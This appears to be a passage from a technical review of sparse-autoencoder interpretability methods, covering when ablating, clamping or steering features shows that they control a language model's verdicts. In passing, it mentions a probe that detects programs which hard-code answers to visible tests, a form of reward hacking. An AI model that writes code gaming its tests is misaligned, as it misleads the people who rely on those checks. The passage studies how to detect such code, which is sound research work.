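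About 82% of verdicts stay the same without the truth direction, and 69% stay the same after the most effective ablation in the study. Large starting margins may partly explain this. Ablating 16 shared features flipped 24% of verdicts on Spanish–English translations but none on statements about classes of animal, where Tiwari and colleagues suspect the margins were too large for a small ablation to overcome.

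Another reason may be that the model's answers had little to do with truth. In a sample of 800 statements, it answered "True" to 710, and at least 388 of those statements were false. The truth direction predicts almost perfectly whether a statement is true, but that information can have only a limited effect on the answers of a model that says "True" nearly every time.

This imbalance also affects how to read the direction of the flips. In the same sample, ablating 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, but there were far more "True" answers to flip. As a share of the original answers, 12.1% of the "True" ones flipped and 4.4% of the "False" ones, which is a much smaller difference in the same direction. Tiwari and colleagues take the 86-to-4 split as a sign that the features carry evidence for "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, which implies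 that at least 70 of the 86 new "False" answers were about true statements. The ablation therefore mostly made the model follow its instruction to deny true statements.

Another experiment shows how a curve can mislead when the dictionary leaves out relevant information. Tiwari and colleagues applied their method to a probe for Qwen3-8B that distinguishes correct programs from ones that hard-code the answers to visible tests. Only 26% of the probe's average margin came from the SAE's reconstruction, and 74% came from the reconstruction error. Ablating 50 features flipped 32.7% of the probe's judgements when it was applied to the reconstruction, but only 2.1% when it was applied to the real activation. These flips were in the probe's judgements, not the model's, but an experimenter who used only the reconstruction would still have greatly overestimated the features' effect on the probe.

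### Few features to break a decision, many to sustain it

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, searched whole models instead of a single layer. They studied how Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B choose between singular and plural verbs, for example after "The athlete that the managers like". A node in their search is either one SAE feature in one part of one layer at one position, or the reconstruction error in one such place. They estimated each node's effect from gradients at ten points between its values on a singular sentence and the matching plural one. This is more accurate in early layers, where a single gradient underestimates the effect.

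They then ran two opposite tests. In one, they kept a group of nodes and set everything else to its average, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained:

share kept = (m with the group kept − m with everything averaged) / (m of the full model − m with everything averaged)

where m is the average margin. In the other test, they set the group to its average and kept the rest. Both tests left the first third of the model alone, because the nodes there respond to particular words and the test sentences used different ones.

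| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes needed to keep most of the preference | about 100 | about 500 |
| Neurons needed to keep half of it | about 1,500 | about 50,000 |
| Nodes to ablate to eliminate it | a few | a few |
| Neurons to ablate to eliminate it | hundreds | thousands |

Destroying the model's preference for the matching verb takes far fewer nodes than sustaining it, probably because the computation works like a chain. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others help carry that information past the words in between, and others promote the matching verb. The signal needs every link, so breaking one stops it. The decision would therefore look concentrated on a curve based only on removing features, but distributed on one based only on keeping them.

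Mean ablation removes the model's preference between the verbs but doesn't flip it. To flip it, an experimenter would have to set the nodes to the values they take in the other sentence.

The node counts make the decision look somewhat simpler than it is, because each error node stands for everything the dictionary misses at one location in the model. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual-stream error nodes from their circuits, performance dropped severely. However, when all the error nodes stayed in place, ablating a few feature nodes still eliminated the preference, so that result does not depend on removing error nodes.

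In another experiment, removing 43 features changed what a classifier's verdict depended on. Marks and colleagues trained the classifier on Gemma's activations to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that it could rely on gender instead of profession. They found 46 features that explained its accuracy. After looking at the texts that activate these features, they judged that 43 were unrelated to profession and set those to zero. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on a balanced set of biographies.

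| Features set to zero | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for profession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.9% | 67.7% |
| 43 random features | 82.3% | 67.3% |
| 43 features judged irrelevant | 51.5% | 76.0% |

Ablating 43 features together made the classifier almost completely stop relying on gender, while ablating random features had no such effect. This is good evidence that a small group of features can control a verdict. But the researchers trained the final classifier themselves, so the language model doesn't give this verdict on its own. Ablating all 43 features at once also leaves open whether ten would have been enough.

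### Changing a name by swapping features

The number of features needed can depend more on the SAE than on the model. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, returned to GPT-2 small and the sentences in which John gives a drink to Mary. They tried to make the model behave as if the sentence contained a different name, or the same names in a different order. In groups of attention heads known to perform the task, they removed a few active features from each head's output or other activations and added a few from the sentence they wanted to imitate. An edit succeeded if the model predicted the same next word as when they copied in the real activations from that sentence.

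The smallest useful edit replaces one feature with another. With SAEs trained on the task's own sentences and limited to three active features at a time, this swap worked about as well as using directions computed from labelled examples. An older SAE design did markedly worse on the same data, and swapping more features helped only slightly. With SAEs trained on general web text, Makelov and colleagues had to edit many features to get a noticeable effect. All these tests used the same model and decision.

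An edit that changes only a few features is not necessarily precise. A dictionary could in principle have a separate feature for every combination of names and order, so that swapping one feature would replace everything about the sentence. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed. A cumulative curve needs a similar measurement, because 16 very strong features may change the activation more than 100 weak ones.

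Their SAEs also split up the order of the two names, which has only two possible values. In one attention head, the dictionaries regularly used ten or more features for it, most of which were active on separate small groups of sentences with nothing obvious in common. Repeated training runs produced similar features more often than chance would predict, so the splitting was not just noise in training. In an artificial dataset of two clouds of points, an SAE with 1,000 features could achieve a lower training loss than one with a single ideal feature for each cloud.

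If an SAE splits a yes-or-no verdict in this way, the cumulative curve will rise gradually because of the dictionary. Comparing the curve with the effect of removing a class-mean direction may reveal this. If removing the direction flips most verdicts but removing any small group of features does not, the SAE may have split a single representation in the model, although the result would be the same if the model summed many pieces of evidence.

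The number of features also varied between tasks. GPT-2 small can complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1715 to the year 17" with a later year. Swapping as few as two features in the outputs of seven attention heads gave the same prediction as copying the real activations in 90% of cases. Without an edit, the predictions matched in 38% of cases. In a much smaller model trained on children's stories, Makelov and colleagues tried to change which animal or sport the model would name after "really loved both". Swapping even eight features had less effect than using directions computed from labels.

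### Reading out a flaw with 220 features

The vulnerability detector described in *SAGE* reaches 95% of its best performance with about 220 features, less than 1% of its dictionary. The experiment measured how many features a separate classifier needs to detect the flaw, not how many control a language model's verdict about code.

The detector's developers froze a language model and trained an SAE on its activations, jointly with a classifier that reads the SAE's features. To find the smallest useful group of features, they took those active on vulnerable code but not on safe code, ranked them by average strength, and limited the classifier to the top-ranked ones. The language model gives no verdict in this test, so the result cannot show what would change its answer.

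We would also expect this kind of training to produce a compact readout. The classifier's errors help shape the SAE, which tends to concentrate information about vulnerabilities in features the classifier can use. An ordinary dictionary could spread the same information over thousands of features. Even for the classifier, the test shows only that the 220 features are nearly sufficient. They may not be necessary, because other features may carry the same information.

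The language model's own verdicts show the difference between readout and control. On a set of C and C++ functions, the detector built on CodeLlama-7B scored 0.79 on a correlation measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. CodeLlama-7B itself scored 0.02 when asked about the same functions. Its activations evidently contained information that a trained classifier could use to find many of the flaws, but its answers hardly reflected that information.

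To test whether a small set of features controls the verdict, an experimenter would subtract the 220 features' contributions from CodeLlama's activations while it answers, and compare how often the verdict flips with how often it flips when 220 random active features are subtracted instead. Since the model's answers barely correlate with the flaws, ablating the features that best reveal the flaws might flip very few verdicts.

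## What a failure to find one feature shows

Suppose an experimenter clamps, ablates and steers the 50 most promising features of a dictionary, and none reliably changes the model's verdict on the C functions. The verdict may be distributed across many features, as Sharma concluded about the aircraft classifier after ablating eight SAE features without changing a prediction. But a verdict that depends on a single feature can give the same null result if the experimenter edits the wrong position, tests the wrong features, or uses a dictionary that has no such feature.

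### Rival explanations and how to test them

If the verdict is distributed across many features, copying the whole activation from the other member of a matched pair should flip it, and so should copying the strengths of a large enough group of features. No single feature in that group should flip it at a strength that occurs on real inputs. The table lists other explanations for a null result, each with a test that distinguishes it from a distributed verdict.

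| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong layer or position | Copy the whole activation from the other member of the pair | The verdict stays the same |
| Too weak an edit | Raise the strength in steps and record the margin | The verdict flips at a higher strength that still occurs on real inputs |
| Too few inputs | Calculate a confidence interval for the flip rate | The interval includes the rate that would count as control |
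| Redundant carriers | Ablate the candidates together, and raise each one alone | Joint ablation flips the verdict, and so does raising any one of them |
| A concept split by the SAE | Ablate the fragments one at a time | Each fragment flips a different group of inputs |
| A signal in the reconstruction error | Exchange only the error between the members of the pair | The verdict flips |
| A dictionary that lacks the feature | Repeat the search with other dictionaries | One feature of another dictionary flips the verdict |

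The controlling feature may also be in the dictionary but not among the 50. To check this, the experimenter can copy the strengths of all 50 at once, and then the strengths of all the other features. If only the second edit flips the verdict, the search missed at least one feature that affects it.

It makes sense to begin the first test in the table with a whole layer. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that copying the activations at every position of a layer has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input, provided the two inputs have the same length and their tokens line up. The experimenter can then copy fewer positions and see when the effect disappears. In one of their examples, a film review with two changed words, copying the early activations of either word moved the answer about half as far as copying the whole layer.

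Many of the influential features that Guo and colleagues tested were never active at the final position, so that position, though a natural choice, is often the wrong one.

The strength of an edit can matter even when two experimenters edit the same features. *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes* (2026) compares edits to one fixed group of linguistic features when different methods compute the features' strengths. The edits can agree or disagree depending on how the experimenter matches their strengths, which is another reason to test several strengths.

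A small test set can easily miss a feature that controls only one kind of flaw. Suppose a feature determines every verdict about one unsafe function, which appears in 2% of programs. A random sample of 40 programs has a 45% chance of containing no program with that function. With 150 programs, the chance falls to 5%.

A test for redundancy requires both single and joint ablations. Hoang and colleagues ablated all the features they had selected for a task together, at the final position, and compared the loss of accuracy with that from ablating 20 random sets of the same number of similarly active features. Across 12 combinations of task and SAE type, accuracy fell by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points, always more than with the random sets. This shows that the groups matter, but showing that the features within them are redundant would also require a joint effect larger than the sum of the separate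 effects.

For the reconstruction error, write the flawed function's activation as r + e and the sound function's as r′ + e′, where r and r′ are the SAE's reconstructions. The experimenter runs the model on the sound function with

new a = r′ + e

so that only the error comes from the flawed function. If the verdict changes to "vulnerable", the error carries enough of the signal by itself. If it changes only with r + e′, the SAE's features carry the signal. The two effects may not add up to the effect of copying the whole activation, so both runs are worth doing.

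When an SAE's dictionary lacks a feature, some of the signal will often remain in the reconstruction error, because the SAE can only approximate the missing direction with other features. Published dictionaries can have large gaps. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* computed directions for 83 concepts in GPT-2 small, each from eight prompts about the concept and eight about other things, and looked for the SAE feature closest to each direction. Only seven concepts had a feature with a cosine of at least 0.5. The same feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Some of the mismatches may be due to the prompts, though, because directions computed from so few are rough.

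The text used to find a feature also affects the result. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a refusal feature that other researchers found using chat-formatted text and that failed to carry over to ordinary web text. Similarly, an SAE trained mostly on prose might have no feature for missing length checks in code.

### A decision about false social norms

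*The Culture Within* examines whether a model acts on the fact that a statement in its prompt is wrong, which is close to deciding whether to report a finding. Each prompt describes a situation, names a country and states a norm that contradicts the country's documented custom. For example, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the prompt claims that people there open gifts immediately, although the documented custom is to wait. The model resists the false norm if its advice follows the documented custom.

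Across 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries, Llama-3.1-8B resisted in 17.6% of its answers, Gemma-3-12B in 16.2% and Qwen-3.5-27B in 42.9%. At the token where the answer begins, the best single SAE feature in Llama predicted resistance with an AUROC of 0.62. All active features together reached 0.72, and the whole activation reached 0.78. The figures for Gemma were 0.66, 0.79 and 0.83.

The researchers conclude that the decision in Llama and Gemma is spread over many directions. This may be true, but the evidence is weak, because they edited no SAE features in either model. The SAEs also fit the activations poorly. At almost every layer, their reconstruction error was larger than the variation between prompts, so replacing every activation with the overall average would have been a closer approximation. The researchers acknowledge that the SAEs lost part of the signal. A signal in the reconstruction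 error, or a feature missing from the SAEs, could explain the low single-feature scores even if the decision is not distributed.

The score for the whole activation also comes from a linear probe, which reads a single direction. In Llama, one direction therefore predicts the decision with an AUROC of 0.78, but no single SAE feature comes close. This shows that "spread over many directions" describes the SAE's features better than it describes the activation, although it doesn't show that the model uses the probe's direction.

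The results for Qwen were more promising. From layer 34 of 64 onwards, its best single feature reached 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.91 to 0.92 for the whole activation. Under a false norm, the layer-34 feature was active for 89% of the answers that resisted the norm and 37% of the others. It was also more active when the model departed from a true norm, so it appears to track whether the model is about to disagree with the prompt rather than whether the prompt is wrong.

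The researchers switched this "resist" feature off or on at every token after the user's text, and did the same with a feature that predicts following the norm. For comparison, they edited a random feature from the same layer.

| Edit to Qwen | Answers that resist | Difference from the same edit to a random feature (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | |
| Resist feature off | 46.2% | +0.2 (−2.2 to 2.8) |
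| Resist feature on | 49.5% | +3.5 (0.0 to 7.0) |
| Resist feature on, tripled | 49.5% | +4.8 (0.8 to 9.0) |
| Follow feature off | 47.8% | +1.8 (−0.5 to 4.2) |
| Follow feature on | 46.5% | +0.5 (−2.2 to 3.5) |

Switching the resist feature on changed about 3% of answers. The test used only 200 prompts, but the intervals are narrow enough to rule out the feature controlling most answers. Tripling the feature's value did not raise the rate further, so the low rate is probably not due to a weak edit. The edits also altered the wording of at least 83% of the answers, but this is limited evidence that they were strong enough, because one changed word early in an answer can alter everything after it.

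The decision was easy to change by changing the prompt. Attributing the false norm to a guide to local customs lowered Qwen's resistance from 48% to 5%, and adding a sentence of doubt from the user raised it to 91%. The models' answers were therefore not too fixed for an edit to change.

It is less certain that the edit was in the right place. When the researchers erased the norm from its own positions before layer 24, resistance rose from 47.0% to 76.5%. Erasing it after layer 36 raised resistance to only 54.5%, so by then much of the norm's influence had already moved elsewhere. But on a second measure, the margin between two prepared answers, erasing the norm after layer 32 still removed 64% of its effect, which suggests that the influence moved later. Later layers could therefore have kept reading the norm directly, regardless of the resist feature's value. Copying the whole activation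 at the edited tokens from a prompt that the model resists would show how much of the decision an edit there could change.

The researchers conclude that many directions carry Qwen's response by these layers and that the feature only reads it out. The experiment supports the second claim better than the first. The researchers chose the two features for how well they predict the answer, but features that predict an answer well often have little control over it. A feature that predicts the answer less well might still control the decision.

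### What counts as one feature depends on the dictionary

The summed toy verdict adds up weak evidence from 20 features. If g is their average strength, the margin is

m = −4 + 6g

A dictionary could have one feature for g, along the direction d₁ + d₂ + … + d₂₀. Ablating that feature on a flawed function lowers the margin from 2 to −4 and flips the verdict. The same model's verdict is therefore localised in this dictionary but distributed in one that has 20 separate features.

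If the 20 directions always appear together, an SAE might well learn the combined feature, because the sparsity penalty favours it. Training favours separate features only if many inputs contain some of the directions without the others.

Llama's response to false norms also looks more concentrated when measured in attention heads instead of SAE features. When the researchers stopped the answer from attending to the norm in any layer, resistance rose by 40 points. Blocking just eight of the 128 heads in layers 12 to 15 raised it by 28.5 points. In Gemma, eight heads accounted for only 9.2 of 52.2 points. A few heads therefore carry much of the evidence into Llama's answer, even though no single SAE feature predicts the outcome well. The two results concern different stages, since the heads bring in the evidence and the features describe the activation at the start of the answer.

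The choice of units can greatly change how many a task seems to need. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, returned to the verb-agreement task for which Marks and colleagues had needed far more neurons than SAE features. Earlier comparisons had counted the numbers that an MLP adds to the residual stream, but Arora and colleagues counted the neurons inside the MLP, before it mixes their activations together. In Llama 3.1 8B, this made the group of units needed for the task about a hundred times smaller.

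A better attribution method closed most of the remaining gap between neurons and SAE features. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, and ablating them removed almost all of it. An experimenter who used the earlier units or the earlier ranking would have concluded that the decision was spread much more widely.

Arora and colleagues also found a neuron with a large effect on a different task. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In most cases, they could change the top answer from the capital to the state by scaling one neuron in layer 23 to between zero and twice its normal activation. For the Dallas question, 257 neurons had high attribution scores, so a decision can involve hundreds of neurons and still flip when one of them changes. This neuron probably affects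 what kind of answer the model gives more than how it works out the capital.

Even two SAEs of the same design can disagree. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained five SAEs on the same layer of an image model, changing only the random starting point. He paired each feature with the one in another SAE whose direction was most similar, under a rule that gave every feature exactly one partner. He then ablated each member of the pair separately and compared the resulting changes in the model's output:

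mismatch = (squared size of the difference between the two changes) / (squared size of the first change)

A pair passed if the mismatch was at most 0.25. In three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of the 2,560 pairs passed. The 12% came from the SAEs with the most active features, about 552 per position. When Li shuffled the partners, none of the 4,608 pairs passed, so the matches were far better than chance. But only 8%, 33% and 58% of the sampled features had a passing partner in all four other SAEs.

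Splitting does not seem to explain most of the failures. Li replaced the partner with up to eight features from the second SAE, chosen to reproduce the first feature as closely as possible. In the setting where 1,790 pairs had passed, this raised the number to only 1,795. A weighted combination of all the second SAE's features raised it to 1,852. Many features apparently had no close equivalent in the second SAE, even as a fixed combination of its features.

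Li's experiments cover image models and random features, not features chosen for their effect on a language model's verdict. A feature that controls a verdict might be more stable than most. Still, it would be unwise to treat a success or failure with one SAE as a fact about the model. Lee and colleagues make a related criticism of causal claims in general, which is that several features may influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to decide which is the real mechanism.

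Repeating the test with other SAEs and with neurons would help. If flipping the verdict takes many small edits in every case, while copying the whole activation flips it reliably, that is good evidence that the model itself combines many pieces of information. A result from one SAE supports a narrower claim, such as "no single feature of this SAE controls the verdict at this layer".

### A positive control with a known answer

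A null result is more convincing if the same procedure has found a single controlling feature where one is known to exist. The toy-model experiments in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* show why this check is useful. The network has to compress 32 artificial features into eight numbers and learns to represent 22 of them well. Because the true features are known, the paper could check whether ablation and steering gave the right answers.

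The author trained a good SAE and a deliberately poor one, and matched each of the 22 true features to the SAE feature with the most similar direction. In the good SAE, every match had a cosine of at least 0.90. Two of the matched features had cosines above 0.999 but were never active when the true feature was present, and ablating them had exactly zero effect. With a real model, an experimenter could easily have taken this as evidence that the features were irrelevant.

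In both cases, the SAE failed because the network had stored two true features in opposite directions along one line, and the SAE had learned a single feature for that line. This SAE feature was active for one true feature but stayed at zero for the other, because the encoder replaces negative values with zero. Pushing the SAE feature in the negative direction still raised the second true feature's output, by 203 times the average change in the other outputs in one case and 310 times in the other.

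The same could happen with code. If a model stored "length check missing" and "length check present" in opposite directions, the SAE might learn a feature only for the second. That feature would be inactive on flawed functions, so ablating it there would do nothing, while steering negatively along it on sound functions might flip the verdict. Checking whether the feature is active on the test inputs would reveal the problem before any ablation.

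The exact failure rates in this work deserve little weight. The abstract says that up to 77% of features that pass a standard similarity test in the poor SAE have no causal effect, but that figure includes matches that failed the test. In a later run with stricter controls on randomness, the figure was 3 of 18. The share of true features with a good match in the poor SAE also changed greatly, from about 11% in the first set of runs to 18 of 22 in the later one. The failure with opposite directions is better established, because it appeared in both SAEs and the network's weights explain it.

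The single-word features that Cho and colleagues studied are reasonable positive controls for a test on a real language model, because even the weakest quarter of them usually had a larger effect than size-matched random features. A procedure that misses these effects is unlikely to detect a feature for missing length checks. But detecting them would not prove that the procedure can detect control over a verdict, because the model's ranking of the word often recovers.

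An experimenter could also test the search on artificial verdicts determined by known features. One verdict could be "yes" whenever a chosen SAE feature exceeds a threshold, and the search should identify that feature. A second could depend on the sum of 20 features, to check that the search doesn't attribute the verdict to just one.

### When one feature seems to be enough

Even a feature that flips nearly every verdict may combine many pieces of evidence that usually occur together, like the combined feature in the toy example. To test this, the experimenter can write functions that contain only some of the evidence, such as an unchecked copy of a string that an attacker cannot control. If the feature is a combination, its strength should fall partway when one piece is missing. Another SAE might also represent the pieces separately.

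More seriously, the edit may work through a route the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen even when the edit copies a value from a real input.

Suppose that two numbers describe part of an activation. The first is 2 on flawed functions and 0 on sound ones, but has no effect on later parts of the model. The second would add 2 to the margin for each unit, but is 0 on every real function, so neither number affects the model's verdicts. The direction halfway between them is v = (0.71, 0.71). A flawed function, at (2, 0), lies 1.41 along v, and a sound one lies at 0.

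Moving the sound function to 1.41 along v changes its numbers from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and adds 2 to the margin. If the margin was −1, the verdict changes to "vulnerable". The reverse edit changes the flawed function's numbers to (1, −1) and lowers its margin by 2. The direction predicts the verdict, and edits along it can flip the verdict either way, but the model never uses the direction. Copying both numbers from the flawed function to the sound one gives (2, 0) and leaves the margin unchanged.

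Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. The direction was in an MLP layer that earlier work had found to contribute very little to the task. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that copying an activation's position along it changes the output as intended. They expect the illusion to be common in MLP layers between two parts of a model that exchange a feature. They think it is less likely in the residual stream, where they found another direction that further experiments supported.

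Tanyel and Ayvaz note that other researchers dispute the dormant-route explanation. Makelov and colleagues point out that one can also describe the same case as two directions whose effects normally cancel, so that an edit along only one of them upsets the balance, but they think it implausible that so many layers would contain such perfectly cancelling pairs.

SAE features are probably less vulnerable to this illusion than directions trained to change the output, because SAE training does not optimize for effects on the output. But choosing the most effective of 16,384 features selects for such effects, so the chosen feature's effect is worth comparing with that of copying the whole activation.

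Tanyel and Ayvaz show that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. If copying one part raises the margin by 5 and copying the whole activation raises it by only 3, copying the rest must lower it by about 2. The part's larger effect doesn't mean it represents the decision more cleanly than the whole activation does.

In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained by distributed alignment search moved the answer about a film review three times as far as replacing the entire review did. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the effect of replacing the input, instead of rewarding larger effects without limit. The usual training also produced effects at some places in the models they studied where copying the whole activation had no significant effect. An SAE feature with a larger effect than the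 whole activation should raise the same suspicion.

### Reading the three methods together

In the table below, clamping sets the feature on a sound function to the strength it has on the flawed partner. Ablation removes the feature from the model's activations on a flawed function. Steering pushes the activations on a sound function along the feature's direction, beyond the strengths that occur on real inputs. "Flips" means that the edit changes most verdicts, the same edit to matched control features does not, and the model still gives a valid answer. The interpretations assume that copying the whole activation at the same place flips the verdict.

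| Clamping | Ablation | Steering | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips | Flips | Flips | The feature is sufficient and necessary on these inputs. It is the only carrier if, with its strength fixed, changes to the rest of the activation leave the verdict alone. |
| Flips | No flip | Flips | Other features can do the same job, or self-repair hides the loss. |
| No flip | Flips | Flips | The feature is necessary, but other features normally supply part of the evidence. |
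| No flip | Flips | No flip | The verdict needs this feature together with others that are absent from sound functions, or the ablation damaged the model generally. |
| No flip | No flip | Flips | The feature is one of many weak contributors, or the push works through a route the model does not normally use. |
| No flip | No flip, because the feature is inactive | Flips only with a negative push | The SAE feature may stand for the opposite quantity, such as a length check that is present. |
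| No flip | No flip | No flip | This feature does not control the verdict, but an untested feature or the reconstruction error still might. |
| Only a group flips | Only a group flips | Only a group flips | The verdict is distributed over this group in this dictionary, unless the SAE has split a single concept or the members are redundant. |
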